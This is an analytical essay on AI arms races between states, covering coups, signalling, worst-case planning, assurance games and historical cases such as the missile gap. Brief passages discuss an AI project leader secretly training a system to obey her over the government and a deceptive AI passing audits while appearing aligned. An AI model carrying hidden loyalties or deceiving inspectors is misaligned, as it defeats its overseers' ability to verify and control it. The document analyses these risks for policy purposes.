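The type shift problem is that A may change. Elections, deaths and coups bring in new leaders, and existing leaders may want more as they become able to get it. The usual models of how states signal their intentions leave this out because they give each state a fixed type. Patell and Guest observe that no official has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring, so rivals may expect the worst of anyone who gets it. They also show in a signalling game that even a small chance of a change in type can make an otherwise convincing promise fail.

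B's fear of A could be considerable even if B were certain that A's present government would never dominate it, because small yearly risks add up. Suppose B sees a 4% chance each year that a government with worse intentions will take over in A. The chance that this happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about a third.

The third premise is too strong if taken literally. States know something about each other's intentions, which is why Britain doesn't treat America's nuclear arsenal as a grave threat. Patell and Guest also think restraint is easier to demonstrate than it seems. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get one, or that A would use it to dominate others, so modest reassurance might be enough to prevent the worst reactions. If the advantage was likely to be temporary, A would only have to show restraint until B caught up. A might also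 prefer to get rich, since ruling the world as a hated tyrant would have drawbacks.

B can know something about A's intentions, but this knowledge becomes less useful as A's potential power grows.

### When a few people control the AI

An aligned AI obeys whoever controls it, and that might not be the government B has been dealing with. Katzke and Futerman raised the danger of a coup, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that it exists even in established democracies. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They might make a whole AI workforce loyal to themselves, build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or keep exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

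Even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power, according to a summary of *AI-enabled coups*. They need soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government. This also gives foreigners some protection, because an order to attack B has to go through many people in A, some of whom might object, delay or warn someone. If AI systems did most of these people's work, a few people could give the order and have it carried out.

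A hidden loyalty would also undermine any proof of alignment. Suppose the head of A's AI project has secretly trained the system to put her orders above the government's. The AI is then aligned with her but not with the government. B's inspectors might correctly establish that it does what its developer intends and still be wrong about who controls it.

Some of A's own citizens share B's worry. Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race partly because he fears that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian regime in power permanently. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside America. People who seize power at home don't always want to dominate other countries, and they may be too busy holding on to power to try. But much of what B had learned about A's intentions would no longer apply, because different people would be in charge.

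### How much of the fear is about alignment

A simple model with illustrative figures can separate the parts of B's fear. B puts the chance that AI will make domination possible at 0.5, and the chance that A will get there, if it is possible, at 0.8. It sees a 0.2 chance that A's AI is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned AI with that much power would be disastrous for B. That leaves a 0.8 chance that the AI is aligned, in which case B sees a 0.5 chance that A would use it to dominate. B's fear, meaning the probability it gives to ending up dominated or ruined, is then

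0.5 × 0.8 × [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5] = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

If A proves that its AI is aligned, the chance of misalignment falls to zero:

0.5 × 0.8 × [0 + 1.0 × 0.5] = 0.20

Even perfect proof has removed only a sixth of the fear. It rules out an accident, but it also makes B certain that the AI would obey an order to dominate. Suppose instead that A proves nothing about its AI, but gives B enough confidence in its aims to lower the chance that A would dominate from 0.5 to 0.1:

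0.5 × 0.8 × [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1] = 0.112

This imperfect reassurance about A's aims has cut the fear by more than half. Adding proof of alignment would reduce it to 0.04.

The possibility of a coup would undo part of the reassurance. Suppose the 0.1 chance of using an aligned AI to dominate applies only to A's government, and B sees a 0.2 chance that a small group will take control of the AI and a 0.7 chance that such a group would use it to dominate. The overall chance that an aligned AI would be used to dominate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, and B's fear rises from 0.112 to about 0.15.

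The model leaves out that a misaligned AI would harm A too. A therefore has its own reasons to prevent an accident, and B can count on A to make some effort even if A cares nothing for B. B has no similar reassurance about domination, because A might gain from it. But A's efforts to prevent an accident may not be enough, especially if A is in a hurry.

The model also gives the two disasters equal weight. B's leaders might think extinction through a misaligned AI would be much worse than life under A's rule. If they counted it as three times as bad, their weighted fear would be 0.4 × [3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5] = 0.40, and proof of alignment would halve it. Many faults would be far less serious than either disaster, so the 0.2 should cover only the dangerous kinds of misalignment.

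Finally, the model treats the probabilities as independent, but they may affect one another. For example, a government determined to dominate might race harder and so be more likely to win.

### Is alignment a side issue?

With these figures, five-sixths of B's fear remains after perfect proof of alignment, so B is mostly afraid of A's power, and alignment is a lesser concern. But this result depends on how the chance of misalignment compares with the chance that A would use an aligned AI to dominate. Perfect proof of alignment would leave B with a risk of 0.4 times the chance that A would dominate, while perfect proof of peaceful aims would leave a risk of 0.4 times the chance of misalignment. Proof of alignment therefore reduces B's risk more whenever B thinks misalignment is the more likely of the two.

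The table keeps the same chances that domination is possible and that A gets there, and varies the rest.

| How B sees A | Chance of misalignment | Chance that A would dominate | Fear before proof of alignment | Fear after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary rival | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Declared enemy | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.384 | 0.38 | 1% |
| Wary rival with careless engineers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 38% |
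| Close ally | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.086 | 0.008 | 91% |

An ally of A would thus have a lot to gain from proof of alignment, while an enemy would gain almost nothing.

Proof of alignment could even make B more afraid. A's generals might hesitate to rely on an AI they didn't trust, and good evidence would remove their hesitation. If, because of the proof, the chance that A would use its AI to dominate rose from 0.5 to more than 0.6, B's fear would exceed the original 0.24.

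Fearon's argument can make alignment matter more, even though it lowers the total. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening things that a government values, such as its cities and its own survival. A misaligned AI might not value either. Suppose B accepts Fearon's view of governments and puts the chance that A's government could ever dominate it at only 0.05, but keeps the chance at 0.5 for a misaligned AI. Its fear is then

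0.8 × [0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05] = 0.096

For a state that trusts its nuclear weapons to deter a government but not an AI, proof of alignment would lower this by almost four-fifths, to 0.02.

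## When it is reasonable to assume the worst

Suppose B's leaders think there is a 20% chance that A is dangerous, meaning that A's government or its AI would attack or dominate B if it could. Better inspections might lower that estimate one day, but B has to decide now what to build. Its decision depends partly on the estimate and partly on the rule B uses for acting on it.

### Three rules for acting under doubt

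Suppose B can hold back, hedge or race. To hedge, B would protect its missile forces and computer networks and keep a research team ready, without trying to overtake A. The table lists B's losses, using invented numbers.

| B's choice | Cost if A is harmless | Cost if A is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 100 |
| Hedge | 5 | 50 |
| Race | 25 | 40 |

A worst-case planner looks at the larger loss in each row and picks the row where that loss is smallest, which is racing, at 40. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. It ignores probabilities, so the planner would still choose racing if the chance that A was dangerous were one in a million.

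If B instead weights each loss by its probability, then at 20% doubt, its expected loss is 20 from holding back, 14 from hedging and 28 from racing, so B hedges. It would hold back if its doubt were below about 9% and race if it were above about 67%.

B could also choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule called minimax regret. Holding back would leave B 60 worse off than racing if A turned out to be dangerous, and racing would leave B 25 worse off than holding back if A turned out to be harmless. Hedging is never more than 10 worse than the best choice, so under this rule B would hedge. The rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when B's advisers cannot agree on any. The drawback is that B would keep hedging even if the danger were extremely unlikely.

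### Possibility or probability

John Mearsheimer made the best-known argument for worst-case planning in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Like Herz, he starts from states that can hurt one another, have no authority above them, and cannot be certain what the others intend, now or later. Since a conquered state can pursue no other goal, he concludes that great powers fear one another and look for chances to gain power, even if all they want is to survive, and that a state is safest when it is much stronger than all the others.

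This argument depends on how little states can learn about each other. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. In a later book, he examines cases that other scholars regard as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the states in these cases continued to mistrust each other and compete for advantage.

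State B can be unsure that state A is harmless without having good reason to treat A as dangerous. Stephen Brooks's *Dueling Realisms* (1997) distinguishes theories in which states respond to the mere possibility of conflict from theories in which they respond to its probability. States that respond to probability will accept a small risk to their security for a large enough gain, such as an economic one. Most governments seem to do this much of the time, since they spend money on things other than weapons.

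In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* and his later *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Charles Glaser objects that worst-case planning can make a state less safe because of the security dilemma. B can't be sure that A is greedy, so uncertainty is a reason not to race as well as a reason not to trust A. A greedy rival and an insecure one also call for different policies. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state presents a harder problem. Rosato accepts that competing is dangerous but doesn't think states can avoid it. His policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, describes how states that arm out of uncertainty set off spirals that can lead to arms races, crises and possibly war.

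In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) and *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that a state that wants only security can often prove it by making a concession that a greedy state would be unwilling to make. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who in the late 1980s accepted deep cuts in missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan and announced large reductions in the Soviet army. A Soviet leader planning to conquer Western Europe would have been unlikely to do all this.

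Yoder and Haynes, in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's idea in a laboratory. If worst-case thinking were unavoidable, costly signals of goodwill would do nothing, and if Kydd's model were exactly right, harmless players would always find a signal that worked. Signals helped the players cooperate, but less than the model predicts, and how much they helped depended on the trust the players started with. Players in a laboratory don't risk their country's survival, so real leaders might well be more cautious.

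Kydd and Rosato both use the end of the Cold War as evidence, and each is partly right. American officials came to trust the Soviet Union enough to sign treaties and cut forces, though not completely. Rosato asks whether a state can be confident of another's intentions, while Glaser and Kydd's arguments only require it to become less doubtful. (Glaser and Kydd, together with Mark Haas and John Owen, answered Rosato in a correspondence published in 2015.) In the table, B should stop racing once its doubt falls below 67%, which is still far from confidence. So even if Rosato is right that great powers never read each other's intentions reliably, B could still be wrong to race.

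### What an AI that nobody can verify changes

Rosato's argument applies at least as well to AI systems as to governments, since a deceptive system can appear aligned. Kydd's remedy works less well for AI systems. If A makes a large sacrifice by limiting its AI programme, B learns something about A's government but less about the AI, because a government that wrongly trusted a misaligned AI might accept the same limit.

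Still, B should not become more doubtful just because the evidence fails to reassure it. If deceptive systems nearly always pass an audit, a pass leaves B's 20% doubt about A roughly where it was. A worst-case planner who then treats A as certainly dangerous has raised that doubt to 100% without any evidence. The more serious problem is that B's advisers may never settle their disagreements. An adviser who starts with a doubt of 2% will recommend holding back, one who starts with 80% will recommend racing, and an inspection report is unlikely to change either mind much. That is a fairly good reason to choose a policy both can accept, such as hedging.

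If A could dominate B permanently, 100 understates B's loss from holding back against a dangerous A. Suppose the loss is 1,000 instead. B should then hold back only if its doubt is below about half a percent. But at 20% it should still hedge rather than race, because hedging limits the loss to 50. Racing becomes the better choice only if hedging stops working. If a superintelligent AI could get past most of B's protections, so that B lost 500 when hedging against a dangerous A, racing would have the lowest expected loss at any doubt above about 4%. B would then act in nearly the same way whether it weighed probabilities or assumed the worst.

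This assumes that a race can't end in disaster. If racing also carried a 10% chance of a ruinous war costing 1,000, that would add about 100 to its expected cost whatever A was like. At a 20% doubt, racing would cost 128 and hedging 104, so B should hedge. A worst-case planner would also switch from racing to hedging, since the worst result of racing is now 1,000 and the worst result of hedging is 500. If hedging could fail completely, all three choices would have the same worst case, and B couldn't use the worst-case rule to choose between them. Writers who say that B must race because the stakes are unlimited have usually ignored the risk of war.

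Worst-case planning is much easier to defend for measures that don't threaten A. The engineers who protect B's missile command network should assume that A's AI will find every flaw, because another backup line is cheap and gives A little to fear. Worst-case planning is harder to defend as a reason for B to race, since A can see that decision and will react.

### How the assumption feeds itself

Now suppose that B, with its 20% doubt, sees A race. B takes it for granted that a dangerous A would race. What it should conclude depends on how likely it thinks a harmless A would be to do the same. If B thinks that a harmless A would race 60% of the time, because it was afraid of B, its new doubt is

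0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.20 / 0.68 ≈ 29%

But B's leaders know that they mean no harm, and may find it hard to imagine that anyone is afraid of them. If they think a harmless A would race only 10% of the time, the same observation gives

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.28 ≈ 71%

With the costs in the first table, B hedges at 29% and races at 71%. A has done the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from B's view of how frightening B itself is. If B races, A's leaders can make the same mistake about B. Each side will then have new evidence against the other, which is genuine in that the rival really is racing.

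Time can make this worse. A harmless A that raced last year out of fear will probably race again this year for the same reason, so B should learn very little from another year of racing. If B treats it as independent evidence and keeps the 10% figure, its doubt rises from 71% to 96%.

If Mearsheimer is right that fear drives even peaceful great powers to compete, then a harmless A would race nearly 100% of the time, and B's doubt after seeing it race should stay at about 20%. Someone who consistently believed this theory would learn almost nothing from a rival's arms build-up. B's doubt rises sharply to 71% only if B believes that it has to race out of fear but that A races by choice, which is the failure of imagination Butterfield described.

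*How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (2023), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, recommends that when China does something Americans dislike, they ask how far it is responding to what America is doing. That is the right question for choosing between 60% and 10%, but people may not be able to answer it.

### What Chinese and American respondents saw

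In 2016, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested for this blind spot with parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States, using imagined confrontations in the South China Sea and Hawaii (*Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, 2024). *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that respondents in both countries attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

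The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before answering. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate in response to such a step, apparently because they took it as a sign of weakness. This suggests that the problem isn't only that people don't stop to think about how they look to the other side. People imagine how a rival thinks based on what they already believe about it, so if they see it as an aggressor, the exercise can make them more afraid.

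The surveys don't show that people would put the chance of a harmless rival racing at 10% rather than 60%, only that ordinary citizens are biased in that direction in scenarios about territory and military force. American opinion has also changed since 2016. Abbe reports that the share of Americans who regarded China as an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024, and thinks Americans may now react more like the Chinese respondents did.

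*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports later parallel surveys in the two countries, from early 2020 and mid-2023. Bell and Quek reminded respondents of four things that theorists expect to calm such fears: that people can sometimes tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the reminders readily reduced the sense of threat. But a sentence or two in a survey is a weak treatment, and years of diplomacy might have more effect.

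Part of the difficulty may be that other people's fears are hard to guess. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group rated nine kinds of possible harm to show why climate change or illegal immigration worried them, and the other tried to guess the answers of those who were worried. Guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. The rest did not, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't help significantly. B's leaders have a harder task than the guessers, who were judging fellow citizens with no reason to deceive them. And since B's leaders trust their own AI, they are in the position of the guessers who saw no danger.

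Leaders have intelligence services and experience, but other research by Kertzer gives limited grounds for hope that they would do better than survey respondents. A review of 162 paired experimental treatments, each tried on both political elites and the public, found that political scientists exaggerate how much the two differ. In three large experiments, people deciding in groups were about as prone to hawkish biases as people deciding alone. Another study found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less when they received new information. If B's national security council behaves like these groups, its early impression of A could be hard to change.

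Abbe, however, describes a simulated arms race with Canadian participants in which pairs got larger joint gains and more peaceful outcomes when both partners were good at taking the other's perspective. So understanding the rival may still help when both sides do it face to face.

### The Soviet Union and the end of the American biological weapons programme

The closest historical case to A and B began on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons and would keep only defensive research. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. In 1972 the two superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no system of inspections. Soviet leaders then greatly expanded their secret programme. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, which was disguised as a civilian drug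 and vaccine enterprise. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

On biological weapons, at least, the United States was a harmless A. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. But Alibek joined Biopreparat in 1975, after the main decisions, so his testimony is much better evidence of what the staff believed than of what persuaded the Politburo.

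Soviet leaders had some reason for doubt. Nixon's advisers considered biological weapons of little use to a country with nuclear ones, so the United States was giving up something it did not much want. By Kydd's standard this was a poor signal, because a government that meant to cheat could have made the same announcement while sacrificing little. Small secret laboratories would also have been very hard to find. American intelligence may have deliberately added to the doubt. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to pass the Soviets false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme. If he is right, Soviet analysts who trusted their best sources would have had good reason to believe, wrongly, that the programme existed.

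But fear of the Americans is far from a complete explanation. The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, before the United States had one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, urged the leadership to use new genetic engineering techniques for weapons. Military money was also a way to rebuild Soviet biology, which had suffered for decades from the state's support for Trofim Lysenko's pseudoscience. The generals got new weapons, which gave them an advantage if the other side kept to the treaty. A state that only feared an American biological attack might have spent heavily on vaccines and detectors, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter one. It is hard to see why it would need such a large offensive programme.

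Few top-level Soviet papers have become public, so historians can't say how much the leaders really disbelieved Nixon and how much they found disbelief convenient. Alibek's account suggests that some officials found it very convenient. In December 1991 he toured former weapons sites in the United States with a Soviet delegation, and what he saw convinced him that the American programme had ended. When he got home, he writes, officials wanted a report saying that the Americans still had one.

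## How mutual doubt leads two safe sides to race

So far B has had to judge whether A is dangerous. But a harmless A may race because it is afraid of B, so each state also has to guess what the other thinks of it. These guesses can lead two states to race even when each thinks the other is probably harmless.

### The assurance game in numbers

Suppose A and B choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. The table gives A's payoffs in invented units. B's are the same with the names swapped.

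| A's choice | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

A does best if both hold back, because racing is expensive and could provoke a war.

If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 10p from holding back and 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p, from racing. Holding back is better when

10p > 4 + 4p, or p > 2/3

If B holds back, A gains 2 by doing the same, but if B races, A loses 4 by failing to race. A therefore needs B's restraint to be at least twice as likely as B's racing. If A thinks B is only 60% likely to hold back, it expects 6 from holding back and 6.4 from racing, so it races. (The game leaves out hedging, and also sabotage, which a state might try instead of racing.)

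*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a general version of this game, in which either state may be a dangerous type that always races. Two harmless states may still race. With these payoffs, they can both hold back only if each thinks there is at most a one in three chance that the other is dangerous. Trust on one side isn't enough. If everyone knows that A is harmless, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is dangerous, A will race, and so will a harmless B, because it can foresee what A will do.

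### Doubt about doubt

Now suppose that A sees only a 10% chance that B is dangerous. A might seem to have little reason to race. But A also sees a 30% chance that a harmless B distrusts A too much to hold back. The chance that B is both harmless and trusting enough is

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

which is just below two-thirds. A expects 6.3 from holding back and about 6.5 from racing, so it races against a state that it is 90% sure is harmless.

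In this example, inspecting B would help A only a little. If A became certain that B was harmless, the chance of B's restraint would rise to 0.7, which is barely enough for A to hold back too. If the chance of a harmless B racing out of distrust were 35% instead of 30%, A would still race. A would gain more by letting B's inspectors confirm that A is harmless. If this removed B's distrust, and A knew that it had, the chance of B's restraint would rise to 0.9.

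B may be making a similar calculation. Suppose B is harmless and 95% sure that A is too, but sees a 35% chance that a harmless A is worried enough about B's distrust to race. B then puts the chance that A is harmless and will not race at 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.62, so B races as well. Each state thinks the other is probably harmless, yet each is right to fear that the other will race. Each may then take the other's racing as evidence of bad intentions, which would deepen the original doubts.

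### How a one per cent doubt can spread

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that a tiny chance of real aggression can make an arms race certain. In their model, two states each decide whether to build a new weapon, and each knows only its own financial, political and moral reasons not to. A state whose reasons are very weak will build regardless of what its rival does.

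Suppose a state loses 12 if its rival has the weapon and it doesn't, and gains 0.1 from being the only one to have it. Its cost could be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. If it thinks its rival will build with probability p, it builds when its own cost is below

0.1 × (1 − p) + 12 × p

Only states with costs below 0.1, or 1% of the possibilities, would build regardless. Because of them, every state sees at least a 1% chance that its rival will build. With p at 1%, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.22, and states with costs up to that level build as well. They make up about 2.2% of the possibilities, which raises p to 2.2%, and the next step raises it to 3.6%. By the tenth step p is about 25%, and by the eighteenth every possible state builds. Leaders reason through these steps before anyone has built anything, and 99% of the possible states would have preferred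 that nobody build.

Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition for fear to spread this far. For every level of cost, the chance that the rival's cost is lower, multiplied by the harm of being caught without the weapon, must be at least as large as the cost itself. Fear stops spreading if low costs are rare enough. Suppose only 2% of possible states have costs below 1. Even if all of them built the weapon, building it would be worth only about 0.34 to a state with a cost of 1, so that state would hold back.

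A decisive strategic advantage could start the spread again. If being caught without the weapon meant a loss of 100 rather than 12, the same 2% chance would make building worth about 2.1, and states with costs of 1 or even 2 would build too. Nobody can measure real leaders' private costs of racing, so we don't know whether the condition holds for AI. But the more leaders believe that losing the race means losing everything, the easier the condition is to meet.

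Fear can't spread in this way if both sides know what one of them wants. This fits the earlier example, in which A did best by proving that it was harmless. But such proof removes only the worry that the other side is afraid. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is dangerous, A will race even if B knows that A is harmless.

Talking can also help, even without proof. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state calls itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to build. Ordinary states say "dove" and hold back if they hear "dove" in return. Moderately tough states say "hawk", because they most want to avoid guessing wrong about the other side. Two hawks recognise each other as moderately tough and hold back, while a hawk and a dove both build. If aggressive states are rare enough, both states in nearly every pair say "dove" and avoid a race that would have been certain without talk.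 Talk would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

The most aggressive states also say "dove", because they want to build while their rival holds back. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet without intending to respect it. Peaceful words from B are therefore weak evidence that B is peaceful, though they can still help two peaceful states coordinate.

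### Taking the first step

If A moves first and B can see what A does, A has more reason to hold back, because a harmless B will match A's choice. Racing then gives A 4 for certain, while holding back gives it 10 if B is harmless and 0 if not. If A sees a 10% chance that B is not harmless, it expects 9 from holding back. A would hold back as long as it put that chance below 60%, compared with 33% when both sides choose at once.

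B may misread A's restraint as racing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's general condition implies that, with these payoffs, moving first helps only if a harmless B would make this mistake less than 40% of the time. If A stopped building a large data centre, B could see that from satellite pictures. But if A stopped a training run and used the same chips for other work, B would see the same buildings using about as much power. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also assume for simplicity that racing never looks like restraint. This assumption fits AI poorly, because A could announce a pause and continue in secret.

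A could also begin with a smaller step. Andrew Kydd's trust game has two rounds, with less at stake in the first. In the version Yoder and Haynes used in an experiment, a harmless player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 for exploiting a partner who cooperates, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the partner exploits it. A hostile player gets 2 for exploiting a partner who cooperates and 1 if both cooperate. In a single round, a harmless player would need to be at least 50% sure that its partner was harmless before cooperating.

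Suppose it is only 20% sure. With these payoffs, cooperation in the first round is still a reliable signal if the stakes are between 40% and 67% of those in the second. Below 40%, a hostile player would cooperate at first to exploit its partner later, when more was at stake. Above 67%, a harmless player wouldn't take the risk. Kydd shows that a suitable range exists however little the players trust each other, but it narrows as trust falls. At 10% trust, the first-round stakes would have to be between 20% and 25% of those in the second.

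Two governments would find it hard to choose an AI concession that precisely. Their estimates of what a six-month pause was worth might differ by more than a factor of two. A second round is also necessary, but a hostile state has no reason to wait for it if one side might win outright during the first.

Kydd concludes that two harmless states can usually identify each other, so conflicts between them are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when states interact over many rounds. Two harmless states eventually learn to trust each other if both can see how each move was understood. But if a state can't tell when its rival has misread it, a single mistake can trap them in conflict, and this can happen with substantial probability even when mistakes are very rare.

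The AI case looks more like the trap, because B keeps its assessment of A's AI secret. A wouldn't know that B had mistaken A's pause for a trick, so it would see B's reaction as unprovoked hostility. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players care only about the current round, so they have no reason to take a loss now to build trust for later, whereas real governments sometimes do.

### What is left of the race if alignment is easy

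None of these games includes misalignment, which most models of an AI race treat as the main danger of going too fast. But A and B have aligned systems, which raises the question of how much of those models would still apply if alignment turned out to be easy.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety work to do, which slows it down but makes a disaster less likely if it wins. The worse a team thinks it would be for a rival to win, the less safety work it does. Disaster can also become more likely when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to skip safety work. If alignment is easy, skipping that work does no harm. The teams would still hate to lose, but the model assumes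 they are already racing, so it can't be used to predict whether they would start.

Katzke and Futerman ask why a state would race. Under the ranking of outcomes in their text, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The table in their paper seems to swap two of these payoffs.) Holding back is then better on average if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one in nine. They therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

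If alignment is easy, loss of control is no longer on Katzke and Futerman's list of dangers, which leaves war and the concentration of power. Suppose this raises the value of racing alone from 2 to 8 and of racing together from 1 to 4. The new values are the payoffs of the game at the start of this section, so the trust that each side needs rises from 11% to 67%. The actual increase would depend on how much of the danger came from loss of control, which Katzke and Futerman don't try to estimate.

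Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a simple formula for when restraint can last. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, and one of them will get there first. The winner receives A and the loser B (payoffs here, not the two states). If only one country accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. Mutual restraint is stable if

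c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 20, the countries are in an assurance game, and each will hold back if it trusts the other to.

Suppose 12 of the 20 came from the risk of misalignment and 8 from misuse and war. If alignment is easy, c falls to 8, which is less than 16, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries then accelerate, but doubt isn't the cause, because everyone in this model has the same information. Sharing the gains could restore the assurance game. If the loser received 70 instead of 20, accelerating alone would be worth only 6, which is less than 8.

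If c fell to zero, both countries would still accelerate, but they would be no worse off than if both had held back. In this model, a race between perfectly safe systems therefore leaves them worse off only to the extent that racing causes some other harm.

### A disaster that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts later, when the race is already under way. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries can avoid c if both hold back. Here, a state assumes that if it doesn't deploy its AI, its rival soon will, so it compares deploying first with coming second.

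Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the AI has a 70% chance of being aligned. A misaligned AI costs each state 200, whoever deployed it, and the loser gets no share of the prize. A state that deploys first can expect

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 0

and a state that comes second can expect

−0.3 × 200 = −60

Deploying first is better by 60. If the disaster is a loss of 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −240 and −300, and the difference is still 60. The disaster lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so making it worse doesn't deter anyone.

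This result depends on the assumption that someone will deploy anyway. If holding back would persuade the rival to hold back too, the disaster would no longer cancel out of the comparison, and a loss of 1,000 would be a strong reason to stop. If alignment is easy, the advantage of deploying first rises from 60 to 90. States would hurry even more, but they would no longer be risking a shared disaster.

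The model changes when a state trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose A thinks its own AI is 95% likely to be aligned and B's only 70%. A then believes deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points. That reduction is worth 50 if a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and 250 if the loss would be 1,000. The paper calls this the "saviour premium". A worse disaster now gives A more reason to race, because A thinks it is protecting the world from B's AI.

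This extra reason to race, the saviour premium, exists because neither state can check whether the other's AI is aligned. In the base case both systems are aligned, so neither state protects anyone by going first. If each could prove to the other that its AI is aligned, the premium would disappear.

### Why confidence in alignment can speed up a race

A government that comes to believe alignment is easy loses a reason to hold back, even if it is wrong. In the opening game, suppose A would value racing alone at 11 if nothing went wrong, but subtracts 3 for the risk that a rushed AI would be misaligned. That leaves 8, which is less than the 10 it gets from mutual restraint, so A holds back if it has proof that B will too. If A stops worrying about misalignment, it values racing alone at 11 and would race even with that proof.

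If alignment is easy, a race is much less likely to end in a disaster for everyone. That could easily outweigh the loss of a reason for restraint, so the loss isn't an argument for keeping AI dangerous. The worrying case is a government wrongly confident that alignment is easy.

It also matters whose AI a government is confident about. If A thinks alignment is easy for everyone, A has no saviour premium and less to fear from B's AI. If A thinks its own engineers have solved alignment but B's probably haven't, it no longer has a reason for caution at home but still fears an accident abroad. B is in much the same position.

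### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them in long-range nuclear missiles. People could count missiles, at least in principle, so this case can't show how states respond to doubts about alignment. But historians now know what the Americans believed, whether they were right, and what they built.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles by 1959 or 1960, and 500 one or two years later. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

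The missile gap actually favoured the United States. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous, slow to fuel and difficult to deploy, and the Soviet Union built very few launch sites for it. By September 1961, American analysts using satellite photographs had lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number was probably about four. The United States already had several dozen intercontinental missiles and at least 80 missiles on submarines.

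President Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted the most alarming claims, but he still expanded the American missile programmes. In March 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. A few weeks earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. By 1967, the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union, which by then really was behind, had more than 1,400 intercontinental missiles by the early 1970s.

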